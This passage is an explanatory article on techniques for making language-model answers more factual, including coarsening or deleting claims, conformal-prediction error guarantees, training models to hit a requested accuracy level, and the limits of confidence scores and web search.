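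Whether coarsening a claim is better than deleting it depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Huang and colleagues give 1 point for a supported exact claim and 0.6 for a supported coarse one, and deduct 1 for an unsupported claim. On this scale, coarsening scores 0.913 per claim and deletion 0.902. Deletion would score higher if the penalty for an unsupported claim were more than about 9 points.

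The researchers also warn that a weak system could look trustworthy by being vague, so they report both how much detail remains and what share of the claims is supported.

### Promising an error rate

Someone has to choose the threshold, and a confidence rating of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of such claims are true. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical technique that sets a threshold using examples with known answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use it to decide which claims to delete:

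1. The model answers $n$ questions, and people check every claim.
2. For each answer, a program finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false claims, where any higher one would have too.
3. It sorts these thresholds and picks the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate.
4. In new answers, it deletes every claim that scores below this threshold.

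With nine checked answers and $\alpha = 0.2$, it picks the eighth-lowest threshold. A tenth answer also needs some threshold to become error-free, and that threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. There is therefore an 80% chance that the chosen threshold is high enough. In general,

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is supported}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The method limits the answer-level error rate, the strictest of the usual measures. In tests on GPT-4's biographies, it raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, but deleted about half the claims. For example, it removed the date and place of birth from the journalist Michael Valpy's biography.

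The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the new questions and answers come from the same mix as the checked ones. It also holds only on average. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were likely to be underrepresented. If three quarters of questions concern famous people and 97% of those answers are error-free, the average can be 90% even when only 69% of answers about everyone else are error-free.

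Jiang and colleagues use a related technique to make answers less specific. A small Llama model answers a quiz question 100 times. A language model starts with the most common answer, adds the closest alternatives, and writes one claim that covers them all. The checked examples determine how many of the 100 answers the claim must cover. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the method changed "Kiev / Kyiv" to "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

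The paper reports higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-4o's 38.2%. But its marking accepts coarser answers than the ordinary marking used for GPT-4o, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Selective Abstraction has its own rule for choosing a threshold, and the three methods promise different things:

| Method | Treatment | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Deletes claims | On average, at least $1-\alpha$ of answers contain no unsupported claim |
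| Jiang and colleagues | Coarsens claims | With a chosen probability, the error rate of the rewritten claims stays below a limit |
| Selective Abstraction | Coarsens claims | With a chosen probability, the share of claims that are wrong falls within a margin of a target |

All three methods depend on new cases resembling the checked ones. Selective Abstraction makes the stronger assumption that individual claims are exchangeable. Claims from one biography tend to be right or wrong together, so checking 50 of them gives less information about the next biography than checking 50 claims about different people. In tests, the actual risk was close to the target on average but varied between runs. Results were less favourable when the researchers chose the threshold using LongFact and applied it to biographies.

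Huang and colleagues also used checked examples to set their thresholds, but they don't claim a full conformal guarantee because they compared many pairs of thresholds on the same examples. They required the estimated share of unsupported claims to stay below 10%, which was a weak constraint because only 7.7% of the claims in GPT-5.4's unedited answers were unsupported.

Thresholds may not work as intended when new cases differ from the checked ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, especially for mathematics problems and strict targets. A company that updates its model would therefore have to check a new set of examples.

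A method can also meet its guarantee by returning an answer with no claims, because the usual measure counts any answer without false claims as a success. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty or nearly empty answers, and proposed reporting how many answers still contain a claim.

### Asking for a level of accuracy

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to write at a requested level of accuracy from the start, which avoids the extra steps of editing an answer afterwards. Mistral-7B wrote biographies and rated each claim by how strongly the model favoured the word "True" over "False" when asked about that claim. The researchers deleted the lowest-rated claims until Wikipedia supported a target share of the remaining ones, such as 80% or 100%. They then trained the model to produce the shortened biography when a prompt asked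 for that level of accuracy.

The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met the target:

| Target | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with target, no training | Prompt with target, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% supported | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% supported | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% supported | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model for more accuracy didn't help. After training, 23.6% of the biographies at the strictest setting contained only verified facts, up from none, but more than three quarters still missed that target.

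The trained model also met its target more often when asked for 100% than when asked for 90%. A biography that is entirely correct is also at least 90% correct, so a user who wants 90% would do better to ask for 100%.

Even a model that judged its own knowledge perfectly would sometimes fail. If it wrote 20 claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, at least 18 would be right in only about 68% of answers. The trained model's 12.6% is far below that. The confidence ratings may be one cause. When Goren and colleagues tried a similar true-or-false rating on gpt-oss-120b, the rating ranked claims worse than chance.

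This method also deletes details, whereas Ellinger and Groh's training on single-answer questions taught models to give a year in place of a date. Like a reward for factual precision alone, this method can favour very short answers.

### Confident errors and missing context

Like DRAG, methods that rely on a model's confidence miss the errors the model is confident about. gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is guessing). That is useful, but many false claims still get high confidence ratings.

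In one example, the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor. At a threshold of 75, Selective Abstraction changed his correct birth year, 1899, to "the 1890s" but kept a false birthplace (St. Paul instead of New York) and a false date of death (August 1993 instead of January 1983). A threshold of 98 removed both errors but left sentences such as "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

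Jiang and colleagues' method can produce similarly useless answers. They trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. It first shortened the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994 to the claim that he was born in 1994. At a higher confidence level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". This gives no information about when he was born, and it isn't a coarser version of the original claim.

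Removing one claim can also change the meaning of another. According to Qwen3-30B's original answer, the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. Editing at a threshold of 90 removed the first figure and left only the claim that the campaign generated $2.8 million in the 2010s, which a reader would naturally take for the total.

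Goren and colleagues checked whether the editing had made claims unclear by changing or removing other claims they depended on. In ten biographies, they found 114 such dependencies, of which only four left a claim too vague to interpret. But the Ice Bucket sentence is clear, so a check for unclear claims could miss it.

The extra steps also take time. On ten biographies, Selective Abstraction raised gpt-oss-120b's average response time from 109 to 281 seconds and gpt-oss-20b's from 8.5 to 80 seconds, even though it coarsened different claims in parallel. Having the models reason for longer took about as much time and lowered risk less. At a threshold of 80, Selective Abstraction lowered gpt-oss-120b's risk from 81% to 64%, while longer reasoning lowered it only to 79%.

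Better scoring tools could reduce the computation required. Chen and colleagues found that a small model that only judges whether a text supports a claim performed on par with much larger language models. By their estimates, it needs about a thirtieth of the computation that gpt-oss-20b needs for the same amount of text.

### What web search changes

If a model can look up Einstein's birthday, it can correct 10 March to 14 March instead of giving only the year, 1879. Chen and colleagues found that giving models a relevant reference text consistently improved their answers. On biographies of little-known people, Qwen3-4B with a reference did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. But the researchers supplied the right text themselves, and a real search may return the wrong page or none.

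Even with the right text, a checker can miss errors. Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims in the answers with plausible false ones. The tools that scored the claims had access to the reference, but the share of error-free answers still dropped sharply as the number of planted errors rose. When the researchers included the same proportion of planted errors in the checked examples, the method met its target again, but it left many more answers empty. The scoring tools couldn't separate the false claims from the true ones, so the method could remove the errors only by deleting almost everything.

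Search results can also support only part of a claim. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the evidence confirms that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't confirm the year given in the draft. Their method would keep Geneva and drop the year. They suggest that an agent could also respond to such a cut by searching again or asking a person to check, which might recover the year.
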